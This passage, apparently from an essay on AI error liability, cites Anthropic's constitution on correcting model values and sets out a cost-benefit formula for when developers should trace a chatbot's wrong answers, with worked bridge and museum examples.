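Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behavior Anthropic intends for its models, addresses a related problem on a larger scale. Because training is imperfect, a model could have harmful values or mistaken views, and Anthropic wants people to be able to correct these "before they proliferate". Anthropic asks Claude to support people's ability to understand and correct its dispositions and actions. This is a reason for an agent to report its errors openly, but it concerns human oversight of the model and gives no procedure for tracing one wrong answer through a company's files.

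A sensible procedure would not trace every error anyway. Chatbots make many trivial mistakes, and people who receive a notice about each one will soon stop reading them. Tracing is worthwhile if

pHr > c

where p is the chance that the error causes harm, H is the cost of that harm, r is the share of it that tracing would prevent, and c is the cost of tracing, including the loss of privacy. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that the bridge error leads to €500,000 of damage, and tracing would prevent half of it. Tracing is then worth up to €5,000. If a model gives the wrong opening time for a museum, with a 20 percent chance of wasting a €20 trip, the same calculation gives €2, which would hardly pay for somebody to read the log.

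These calculations are easier to do afterwards, because a developer rarely knows what a user did with an answer. The planner may have asked about the bridge out of curiosity. An easy first step is therefore to ask the user whether anything depends on the answer, and to trace further only if something does.

The formula also includes everybody's losses, but the developer pays for most of the tracing. A developer that considers only its own costs will trace too few errors unless the law or its customers make it pay for the harm. The new directive would make it pay for the driver's injury, but not for the damage to the county's bridge or the firm's lorry.
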